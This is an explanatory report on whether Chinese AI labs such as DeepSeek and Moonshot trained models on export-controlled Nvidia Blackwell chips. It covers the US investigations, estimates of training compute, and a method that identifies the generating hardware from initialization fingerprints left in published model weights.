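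Kratsios also had reasons to publicise the allegations, though these don't show that he made them up. The administration was developing a position that could justify action against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on the same day that he was considering a trade blacklisting and sanctions for Moonshot. American AI companies had also been pressing for tougher action against copying.

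Moonshot did not respond to Reuters or CyberScoop, and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters. Five days later, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the American accusations as lacking "any actual evidence", but its statement addressed distillation and did not mention chips.

The silence of DeepSeek and Moonshot is weak evidence against them, because a company that had used only lawfully bought Hopper chips could easily have said so. But a lab legally renting chips in Thailand would also have kept quiet, to protect its supplier from American pressure. Any statement about chips could have caused trouble for Moonshot, which was in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $50 billion before a planned share listing in Hong Kong.

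### Competing accounts of Moonshot's chips

Three people with knowledge of the matter soon supported part of what Kratsios had said, telling The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells (*Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*, 2026). Two of them said the company wanted more for future models such as K4.

However, the same outlet's sources gave a different location. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* relays The Information's account that Moonshot used two Chinese firms with Blackwells in their own data centres. Neither had enough chips for K3, so Moonshot reportedly had to link eight-chip servers across data centres. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* also says Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers. If those data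 centres were in China, whoever brought the chips there almost certainly broke the export rules, but Moonshot may have been only a customer.

On 31 July Bloomberg reported a third source of computing for Moonshot, about 20,000 Hopper chips supplied by Alibaba, one of the lab's largest investors. It reported that these chips were a key part of the computing power behind the Kimi models. According to Rooprai's summary for Reuters, Bloomberg also reported that Moonshot could access Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. The Next Web reports that a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed the Southeast Asian channel but did not say whether the company bought or rented the chips.

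Several of Bloomberg's sources said the Alibaba chips were H200s. Alibaba called this "completely groundless", but it didn't deny supplying 20,000 chips and would not say what type they were. Both sides could therefore be partly right. H800s bought in 2023 would be lawful, whereas H200s that entered China before 2026 would have needed a licence that was very hard to get. The chips could also be outside China, since The Next Web says their location is unclear.

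The Alibaba cluster also complicates the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwells. If the 20,000 chips are H800s or H200s, together they have about the same arithmetic speed as 8,800 B200s, several times DePue's estimate for V4-Pro. Moonshot might have done most of K3's training on them and used Blackwells for the rest. DePue's match for K3 makes it more likely that Moonshot had some Blackwells, but it can't show how much of the training ran on them.

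These accounts could all be true, since a lab short of chips would take them wherever it could. They agree that Moonshot had access to Blackwells, which is now fairly likely. But they differ on where the chips were and on what terms Moonshot used them, and whether there was a violation depends on those facts. Documents could settle this, but Moonshot disputes the Chinese financing filings that come closest to doing so.

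### Investigations and sanctions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot are getting access to advanced American chips, a spokesperson confirmed in July 2026. Schwartz (2026) reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that an administration official called discussions about adding Moonshot to the Entity List preliminary.

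As of early December 2026, no public record shows that the United States has charged or sanctioned DeepSeek or Moonshot, or put either on the Entity List. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but the Commerce Department cited the company's support for China's military modernisation, not chip smuggling.

BIS has acted against possible suppliers. In November 2026, it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including Megaspeed, to the Entity List, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to ChinaTechNews.

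The listing shows that BIS can blacklist a company for risk alone, without proving a violation. It could presumably have done the same to DeepSeek at any time since the State Department official's interview in June 2025. That it hasn't might mean the evidence is weaker than officials implied, but Washington may also want to protect its sources or avoid a quarrel with Beijing during trade talks. If Moonshot only rented its Blackwells from an independent company in Thailand, there may have been no violation.

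## Estimating how much compute a model took

Press reports have attached numbers of chips to particular models, such as several thousand Blackwells for DeepSeek's V4 and 20,000 Hoppers for the Kimi series. Outsiders can't check who owned those chips, but they can work out roughly how much arithmetic a published model needed, and so whether a cluster of that size makes sense. The standard estimate uses two numbers:

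training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Researchers often estimate training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for any one token.

### Where the 6 comes from

For each token, the computer does three small calculations with every active weight, and each consists of one multiplication and one addition.

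To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running total, which feeds the next layer. It then compares the prediction with the actual next token and passes an error signal back through the layers. It multiplies that signal by the same incoming number and adds up the results to find how the weight should change. It also multiplies the signal by the weight and adds up those results to get the error signal for the layer below. Each multiplication or addition counts as one FLOP, so each weight takes 2 FLOP per token on the way forward and 4 on the way back.

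Updating the weights takes more arithmetic, but this happens only once per batch. With batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, as in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the update adds negligible compute per token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights that process a token count towards that token's compute. Each expert layer of Kimi K3 has 896 experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token, according to codepointer's newsletter article *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Two more experts process every token. The 880 experts the router doesn't pick do no arithmetic for that token, forwards or backwards, so they add nothing to its compute. Other tokens in the batch go to those experts and train them. Spreading the experts over many chips can slow training down, but it doesn't change the number of operations.

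Using total parameters overestimates the compute for models that use only some of them per token. The estimate would be 18 times too high for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and about 27 times too high for K3.

The formula 6ND omits some of the arithmetic in attention, the part of the work in which the model compares tokens with one another, because that arithmetic multiplies numbers derived from the tokens and involves no weights. In ordinary attention, this work per token grows with the length of the text. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek began V4's pretraining with passages of about 4,000 tokens, lengthened them in stages to a million, and designed a compressed form of attention to reduce this work. 6ND therefore slightly underestimates the compute for training on short passages and may underestimate it more for long ones.

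### Checking DeepSeek-V3

V3 is a good test case because DeepSeek disclosed both the inputs to the formula and the hardware. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The report also says that pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s. An H800 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so in that time the chips could have done, at most:

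2.664 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilization of about 35%. This is ordinary for a large cluster, where chips always lose time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest version of its Llama 3 model. Spread across 2,048 chips, 2.664 million chip-hours is about 1,300 hours per chip, or 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months.

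(DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, at which an H800 is twice as fast. Measured against that speed, utilization was only about 17%. The 35% is best read as a conversion rate between 16-bit peak speed and useful work.)

The formula also agrees with an outside comparison. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says V3 took about a tenth as much compute as Llama 3. The largest Llama 3 model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11 times V3's total.

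This makes DeepSeek's account plausible, because many false accounts would have failed the test. At 16-bit speed, even perfectly efficient H800s would have needed about 920,000 GPU-hours, so a claim of 500,000 GPU-hours would have been very hard to believe. A claim of 10 million would have implied that the engineers wasted more than 90% of their chips' capacity.

But the test is loose. Any figure between about 1.8 million and 3.7 million hours would imply a utilization between 25% and 50%, which few people would have questioned. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters from the published weights, but they must rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens and hours. A lab could easily choose false numbers that are consistent with each other. The test also can't distinguish H800s from H100s, which have the same arithmetic speed, so the calculation would be the same if DeepSeek had secretly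 used 2,048 H100s.

### The 2026 models

For the newer models, Will DePue of Unemployment Labs worked backwards from an estimate of the compute to the number of Blackwell chips that could have supplied it. DePue assumed 35% utilization and a training run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
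| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000 to 2,500 | 750 to 6,000 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 to 1,500 | 250 to 4,500 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 1,000 to 8,000 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500 to 600 | 200 to 2,000 | 10 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100 to 1,650 | 400 to 6,500 | 16 |

DeepSeek disclosed that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One B200 running at 35% of its 16-bit speed would need about 143,000 days for this. The run would therefore take 71 days on 2,000 chips or 57 days on 2,500. The ends of DePue's range are also possible in principle, since the run would take a little over six months on 750 chips and 24 days on 6,000.

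DeepSeek published the parameter and token counts for both V4-Pro and V4-Flash, yet DePue's range for V4-Pro is proportionally as wide as the one for K3, and the range for V4-Flash is the widest of all. Those two counts are enough to estimate the compute fairly well, but not the number of chips, because DeepSeek hasn't said how long the run lasted or how efficiently the chips worked.

The formula alone gives about 650 to 870 chips for V4-Flash over six to eight weeks, which is within DePue's range but below DePue's best estimate. DePue may have allowed for another factor, such as the difficulty of keeping chips busy with so small a model.

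Moonshot AI's summary for K3 lists 104 billion active parameters but no token count. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for *Kimi K2*, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the same as V4-Pro. If it used 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did, the total was about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Across these two cases, pretraining in two to three months would require 1,600 to 5,000 B200s. DePue's best estimate is in the lower half of that range and implies roughly 13 to 30 trillion tokens.

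The estimate for MiniMax-M3 can at least be compared with the training compute of its predecessor, M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives 9.8 billion active parameters and 29.2 trillion tokens for M2, which works out to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On DePue's assumptions, 500 to 600 Blackwells would perform 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation, which is a believable increase from one generation to the next.

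DePue's estimate for V3 matches the number of chips that DeepSeek disclosed, but this confirms the method less than it seems to, because the estimate assumes 35% utilization, which is also what V3's own figures imply. The match shows that the method works for a lab with utilization like DeepSeek's in 2024. Utilization on Blackwell clusters might be higher or lower, and might well be lower at first for a lab new to them.

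Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, also had to use other methods to estimate training compute for several models because their developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate.

All of DePue's figures also rest on the assumption that the same chips generated a model's starting weights and trained it. If a lab generated the starting weights on Blackwells but trained the model on other chips, the estimated number of Blackwells would be wrong, though the compute estimate would be unaffected.

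### What the estimate leaves out

6ND counts the tokens that went into the final model, once each. Labs do a lot of other computing to get there.

Some compute goes into repeated work. When training becomes unstable, engineers can go back to a saved copy of the weights and train again from there, and the discarded stretch doesn't appear in the token count. DeepSeek says it never had to do this for V3. With V4, its engineers ran into sudden jumps in the model's error, and going back to an earlier copy solved the problem only temporarily. They eventually found two techniques that kept the training stable, but they didn't say how much compute they had lost by then.

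Labs also run many experiments before the final training run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in V3 and Llama 3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A lab can adopt methods that others have published, so DeepSeek didn't use all of this compute itself, but it still had to test the methods together.

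Final training runs may account for less than half of what AI companies spend on research computing. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reached this conclusion by comparing total spending on research computing with the cost of final runs at MiniMax, Zhipu and OpenAI. For MiniMax, Epoch AI compared reported spending from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 with the cost of final runs for models released in 2025, because a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it. Most of the figures for final runs are estimates in FLOP that Epoch AI converted into dollars. They could be off by a fair amount, but the figures for total spending come from the companies' accounts.

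Generating synthetic data usually adds only modestly to the compute a model took. Each token requires only the forward calculation, about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so generating a trillion tokens with a model the size of Kimi K2 would take about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of K3's pretraining. The compute rises if the lab generates many versions and throws most of them away.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to bound. The model generates attempts at tasks, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and training on those attempts takes another 6. For K3, Moonshot trained nine separate teacher models and combined them into one, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual computers where the model practises tasks, for training and evaluation. If each sandbox accounted for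 20,000 tokens of training, the total would be about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of K3's pretraining. At 200,000 tokens each, it would be 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not far below the lower estimate for pretraining. Both token counts are guesses, but the higher one is plausible for a model built to carry out long tasks.

Serving users takes chips too, and Moonshot ran so short after K3's launch that it had to pause new subscriptions.

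A lab's total need for chips is therefore well above the estimate for any one run. DePue estimates that the five clusters in the table cost more than half a billion dollars and thinks the labs have probably spent billions on controlled chips overall. The second figure is much more speculative, and if the labs rented the chips, somebody else paid for the hardware.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and its 60,000 chips

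A public argument about DeepSeek in 2025 was largely about what such figures include. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. DeepSeek added up the GPU-hours for pretraining (2.664 million), for training the model to handle longer texts (119,000) and for post-training (5,000), then multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

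Few people paid attention to that sentence when the release of its reasoning model R1 made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Many took $5.6 million as the price of building a leading AI model, and some concluded that export controls were pointless if so little hardware was enough. Sceptics replied that DeepSeek must have far more chips than it admitted. SemiAnalysis's estimate of over 60,000 chips, which the House Select Committee later repeated, seemed to prove them right.

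Both numbers could be correct, since one describes a single training run and the other describes all the chips the company could use. Running 60,000 chips for a year would provide about 526 million GPU-hours, and V3's official training would account for roughly half a percent of that. The comparison is rough because the estimated stock included slow H20s as well as fast H100s. DeepSeek could have used the rest for experiments, other models and serving users.

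DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure also leaves out the cost of buying the chips, because it is based on a rental price. At about $25,000 per chip, roughly the price of an H100, 2,048 chips would cost $51 million, about nine times DeepSeek's figure, excluding networking equipment and electricity. Pricing the run by the hour is reasonable, since the owner can use the cluster again, but a newcomer with only $5.6 million could not have repeated the project.

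The 5,000 hours of post-training illustrate how narrow the accounting was. In that stage, DeepSeek used outputs from a model in its R1 series to teach V3 to reason. That model contributed to V3's quality, but training it could hardly have fitted into 5,000 hours, so the compute it took must belong elsewhere in DeepSeek's budget.

People who cited the $5.6 million figure as an argument against the export controls were comparing the cost of one training run with other companies' whole budgets. But a large total stock of chips doesn't show that DeepSeek's technical report was false, because DeepSeek never said that 2,048 chips were all it had.

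### The same compute from different chips

A FLOP is the same operation on any chip, so you can't tell from the total which chips were used. The next table shows how many chips of each type it would take to complete V4-Pro's pretraining in 60 days at 35% utilization.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2,250 | 2,400 |
| H800, H100 or H200 | 989 | 5,400 |
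| A100 | 312 | 17,000 |
| H20 | 148 | 36,000 |

In practice, utilization would differ between chips, and a cluster of 36,000 H20s would be awkward to run. But the Hopper option is quite realistic. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese labs with access to these chips could build AI supercomputers that perform about as well as the best American ones, at roughly 50% higher cost for training.

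Chinese chips could also supply the compute in principle. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips roughly equal 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwells in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, about 7,000 to 7,600 910Cs would match the B200s in the table. The real number would probably be higher, because the 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains. A lab's documents may not show which chips it used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a study of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform, found that Zhipu was the only notable lab whose training documentation disclosed using Ascend chips. According to the study, DeepSeek is widely reported to train on them but hasn't disclosed this in its technical reports.

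The amount of compute used to train a model is weak evidence of which chip was used, as Kimi K3 shows. The 20,000 Hopper chips that Alibaba reportedly supplied to Moonshot could have done all of K3's pretraining in 16 to 34 days, depending on the number of tokens. Two or three thousand Blackwells could have done it in a few months. The compute estimate fits both accounts equally well, and the reason to prefer Blackwell is the patterns that DePue found in the weights.

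## Identifying the chip from the published weights

Before training a model, a lab initializes its weights with pseudorandom numbers. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, found that the type of chip that generates these numbers determines how they are arranged, and that parts of the arrangement remain in the finished model as a hardware fingerprint. In a report of 12 November 2026, DePue matched six models from four Chinese labs to Blackwell chips.

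The evidence that Blackwells generated those starting values is very strong. Blackwells probably also did the training, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### How a chip arranges random numbers

A computer produces pseudorandom numbers by following a fixed recipe, called a generator. PyTorch, a widely used program for training AI models, uses a generator named Philox, according to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026). An engineer supplies a starting number, called the seed. The same seed with the same settings always gives the same results, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

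A large model needs billions or trillions of starting values, so a GPU divides the work of generating them among many threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. The seed determines a fixed list of numbers for each thread. The first thread fills the first weight with the first number on its list, the second thread does the same for the second weight, and so on. Once every thread has filled one weight, the first thread fills the next empty weight with the second number on its list.

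The thread count therefore determines which weight each number fills. Suppose thread A's list begins A1, A2, A3, thread B's begins B1, B2, B3, and so on. The table shows how three threads and four threads would fill the same twelve weights.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |
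| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |

The threads' lists are the same in both cases, but only the first three weights get the same value, and the two rows would not agree again even in a longer table. In general, if there are T threads and we count everything from zero, weight i gets number ⌊i/T⌋ (i divided by T, rounded down) from the list of thread i mod T (the remainder). Two different thread counts can give a weight the same value only in the first round, when ⌊i/T⌋ is zero for both.

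On Nvidia's chips, the thread count depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. For a large enough table of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core.

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

(The SXM is the version of the H100 that labs generally use in large clusters.)

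With the same seed, an H100 and a B200 would produce the same first 270,336 weights in a table, but nearly all the rest would differ. In a table of a billion weights, about 0.03% would match. The arrangement doesn't affect how well the model learns, which is presumably why few people had paid attention to it.

### What survives training

Some of a model's weights barely change from their starting values, even after training on trillions of tokens. Developers usually reserve some tokens in the vocabulary for later use, and these never appear in the training text. The table that a model uses to read its input has a row of weights for each token, often several thousand per row. The training text provides no information for adjusting the reserved tokens' rows, so those rows can keep their starting values almost exactly.

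Most other weights change a great deal in training, but they too keep a faint trace of their starting values. A trained weight is its starting value plus all the changes from training, so if those changes are mostly unrelated to the starting value, a little of it remains in the sum. Owen quotes DePue calling this a "weak but measurable relationship".

Statisticians measure such relationships by correlation, which is 0 when two sets of numbers are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. If the changes are typically k times as large as the starting values, then:

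correlation = 1 / √(1 + k²)

If training changed the weights by 100 times their starting size, the correlation would be about 0.01. That is too small to see in a single weight but easy to detect across many. In n unrelated pairs of numbers, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n, which is 0.0001 for 100 million weights. A correlation of 0.01 would be 100 times that, or "100 sigma", where one sigma is the typical size of a chance result.

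Earlier research on a different question supports the idea that traces of initialization survive. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to tell whether one model descends from another, for example to catch a company that has copied a competitor's weights. They fed random text to a newly initialized, untrained model and found that about 20% of the tokens in its vocabulary accounted for its top predictions on 80% of the inputs. Which tokens these were depended on the seed.

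Tong and colleagues then trained small models from four different seeds on about 10 billion tokens each. Every trained model's preferences still correlated with those of its own untrained version, whereas models from different seeds showed no significant relationship. The correlation was tiny, about 0.006, but it leveled off instead of fading to chance. It remained detectable after further training on very different material, including children's stories and computer code.

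DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, a frontier model, on about 3,300 times as many tokens as these small models. There is also some evidence that certain traces of the seed fade with longer training. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) looks for traces of the seed and the order of the training data in text generated by models trained on up to a trillion tokens. Its results suggest that models trained for long enough on the same data come to behave alike. But generated text is a much more indirect trace than the weights, which DePue could compare number by number.

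Neither of these papers tries to identify hardware. Tong and colleagues repeated their first experiment on several types of GPU only to check that the preferences appeared on all of them. DePue's new step was to recover the thread count as well as the seed.

### Searching for the seed and the layout

DePue did not know the seed or the layout (the arrangement of the numbers) behind any of the Chinese models, so the search program tried different combinations of seed and thread count. For each combination, it worked out the starting values that would have been produced and compared them with the published weights. A correct seed with the wrong thread count gives almost no match, because nearly all the numbers are in the wrong places, so a successful search identifies both.

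There are a great many possible seeds, but engineers often choose simple ones. Tong and colleagues used 42, 123, 1000 and 2000.

DePue's search covered roughly six trillion combinations, so some wrong ones will look good by chance. A standard approximation for the best of N chance results is √(2 ln N) sigma, which is about 7.7 for six trillion, and DePue's own figure is about 8. A 6-sigma match would therefore be worthless here, although it would be impressive in a single experiment. For the six models that match Blackwell, the best results ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

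DePue also set some of the weights aside during the search. Owen explains that after the program had picked the best combination, DePue tested it on those weights without adjusting anything. This is a much stricter test, because a combination that matched the first set of weights by luck would not be expected to match the second. Even the weakest individual test that DePue reports reached 20 sigma.

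These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how confident anyone should be in the overall conclusion. A match of 1,385 sigma isn't 28 times as convincing as one of 49. Tong and colleagues similarly warn readers of their own results not to treat one absurdly small probability as stronger evidence than another. If DePue is wrong, the mistake is probably in an assumption that the sigma figures don't test, such as that only a B200 or B300 would produce the 148-core layout.

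### Checks on known models and real chips

For 24 models, the developer had publicly said which hardware it used, and DePue's method gave the same answer every time. A method that was wrong one time in ten would have about an 8% chance of making no mistakes in 24 cases, so this is good evidence that the method is reliable, though not that it never fails.

The check is most useful for Blackwell if some of the 24 models were trained on Blackwell chips. DePue singles out Nvidia's own model, Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training, and its weights match the 152-core layout.

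DePue also tried to reproduce the starting values of two Chinese models on physical chips. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports the results. Standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

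The identical rows are the most persuasive evidence in the report because interpreting them requires hardly any statistics. Hundreds of rows of numbers don't match exactly by accident. The match also shows that DePue correctly understood how PyTorch distributes the numbers on these chips. K3's thirteen rows are a much smaller sample than 469, but each row contains many numbers, and K3 also has a strong statistical match. The physical tests do not identify the exact product. A B200 has as many cores as a B300, so DeepSeek could have used either for V4-Flash.

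DePue published the checking code and samples of the weights so other people can repeat some of the experiments. On 16 November, four days after the report came out, Antipov wrote that no one had yet independently confirmed all its findings. The test on V4-Flash should be fairly easy to repeat, since it needs only the published weights, the recovered seed and a short time on a rented B300.

### Which models match which chips

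The table shows the models from the four labs whose newest releases match Blackwell.

| Lab | Model | Released | Cores | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 132 | Hopper |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 132 | Hopper |
| | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
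| | Kimi K2.7-Code | Six weeks before K3 | 132, with a small part at 148 | Hopper, with a small part from a B200 or B300 |
| | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
| | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
| | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |

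For all four labs, earlier models match Hopper and later ones match Blackwell, with no switch back. If the matches were errors, they would probably be more random, and some older models would match Blackwell, which wasn't on sale when the labs made the earliest of them.

DePue found that Moonshot had built Kimi K2.7-Code on the older Hopper weights, but that a small part of the model matches a B200 or B300. When engineers add a component to an existing model, they fill its weights with new starting values, which carry the fingerprint of the machine they are using at the time. So Moonshot probably had access to some Blackwell chips before it released K3. One model can therefore contain traces of two chip generations, and looking only at the small part would give a misleading idea of how Moonshot made most of this one.

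K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with more post-training. If so, the six matching models come from only five initializations, and K3.1 Pro's fingerprint is not evidence of which chips Moonshot was using in the autumn of 2026. For the same reason, if an American company adapted K3 on its own Hopper chips and published the result, that model would match Blackwell too.

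Investigators therefore need to know whether a company trained a model from scratch before they treat a match as evidence about that company. Research on seed traces can help establish this. Tong and colleagues tested their method on 58 models from a benchmark that includes fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of other models, and it did as well as the best existing method. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a version for cases where the original starting weights are unavailable. It looks for strong preferences that two trained models share.

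The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and another Chinese developer, StepFun, all match Hopper. These companies may still have Blackwells and be using them for models that they haven't released or whose traces are too faint to read.

A Hopper match is also much less useful than a Blackwell match for judging whether a lab used its chips legally. The H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 cores, but Chinese companies could buy H800s without a licence until October 2023, whereas H100s have needed one since August 2022. DeepSeek and Moonshot said they used H800s for their earlier models. The fingerprints are consistent with that, but they would look the same if the labs had used smuggled H100s. The ambiguity doesn't matter for Blackwell, because the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 all need a licence.

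LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has no Nvidia fingerprint in its published weights. This fits Meituan's statement that it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips designed specifically for AI. But it only weakly confirms the statement, because the fingerprint can be missing for other reasons, such as the lab using different software to generate the starting values. Antipov points out that a missing fingerprint also can't establish what hardware a lab used later.

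### The AMD alternative

At least one other chip can produce the same thread count as the Blackwells. DePue confirmed that AMD's MI300X reproduces their layouts when engineers configure it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. The MI300X has 304 units, so a lab that did this would leave at least half of each chip idle or use that part for something else.

DePue told Nvidia's and AMD's chips apart by tiny differences in the starting values they produce. Turning the generator's output into a starting value involves a calculation that the chip can only do approximately, and the two companies' chips sometimes get slightly different answers. DePue found 377 places in V4-Flash where they would differ. According to Owen, the published weights matched Nvidia's answer in 363 of them and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, possibly because training had altered them slightly. These results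 rule out AMD for V4-Flash.

The same test couldn't identify the chip manufacturer for the other five models, probably because too few of their starting values had survived training unchanged. The two manufacturers' chips produce starting values that differ so little that even slight changes during training would hide the difference. DePue still considers AMD very unlikely for these models, because a lab would have had to set up every chip in a large cluster in this odd way.

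That argument is particularly strong for MiniMax-M3, since 148 would be a strange number of units to choose on an AMD chip. It is a little weaker for the other four models, because 152 is half of 304, and an engineer might have a reason to split a chip in half. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Ant Group would all have had to split the chip this way, and at least DeepSeek was using Nvidia chips for a model it released at the same time. It is far more likely that they used the standard Nvidia product.

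Even if one of the labs did use AMD chips, those would still have been controlled. The legal position would differ slightly, because the MI300X is slow enough to qualify for the case-by-case licence reviews that BIS introduced in January 2026, whereas Blackwell chips are too fast.

### Other numerical differences between chips

The chip can also affect the output of a finished model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same model, prompt and software can produce different text on different GPUs. This happens even under greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token rather than sampling at random.

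One cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also add up huge numbers of terms, and different chips may do so in different orders. Occasionally the difference changes which of two almost equally probable tokens the model outputs, and the text diverges from that point.

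Cooper and colleagues treat these differences as a nuisance and look for a faster way to remove them. In principle, an investigator could use them as evidence. With a model's weights and a detailed record of its outputs, the investigator could run the model on several types of chip and see which one best reproduced the record. But this would identify the chips a company uses to run the model for its users, which may not be the chips it used to train the model.

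Applying the same idea to training would be much harder, because the investigator would have to repeat part of the training with the same data in the same order, and labs keep both private. The exception is the weights' starting values, which don't depend on the training data, so an outsider who has recovered the seed and the layout can recalculate them.

### From initialization to training

Generating the starting values is a very small part of making a model. A single Blackwell server could generate trillions of them quickly, while training takes thousands of chips and several months. The fingerprint alone is therefore compatible with a lab that had a handful of Blackwells and did nearly all the work on other chips.

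The starting values were probably generated on the same type of chip that did the training. A training program normally generates them when a run begins, on the machines that will do the training, and a lab would rarely have a reason to generate them elsewhere. The check on 24 models also provides some support for this. The traces of initialization matched the hardware the developers had disclosed every time, so starting a model on one type of chip and training it on a completely different one can't be very common.

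However, companies that disclose their hardware may not be typical. A lab short of chips has more reason to combine whatever it can get, and Moonshot reportedly had 20,000 Hoppers from Alibaba as well as its Blackwells. If it began training K3 on Blackwells and moved the run to Hoppers a week later, K3's fingerprint would be the same as if it had stayed on Blackwells. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra matches the GB200, but its technical report names that chip for only one phase of training.

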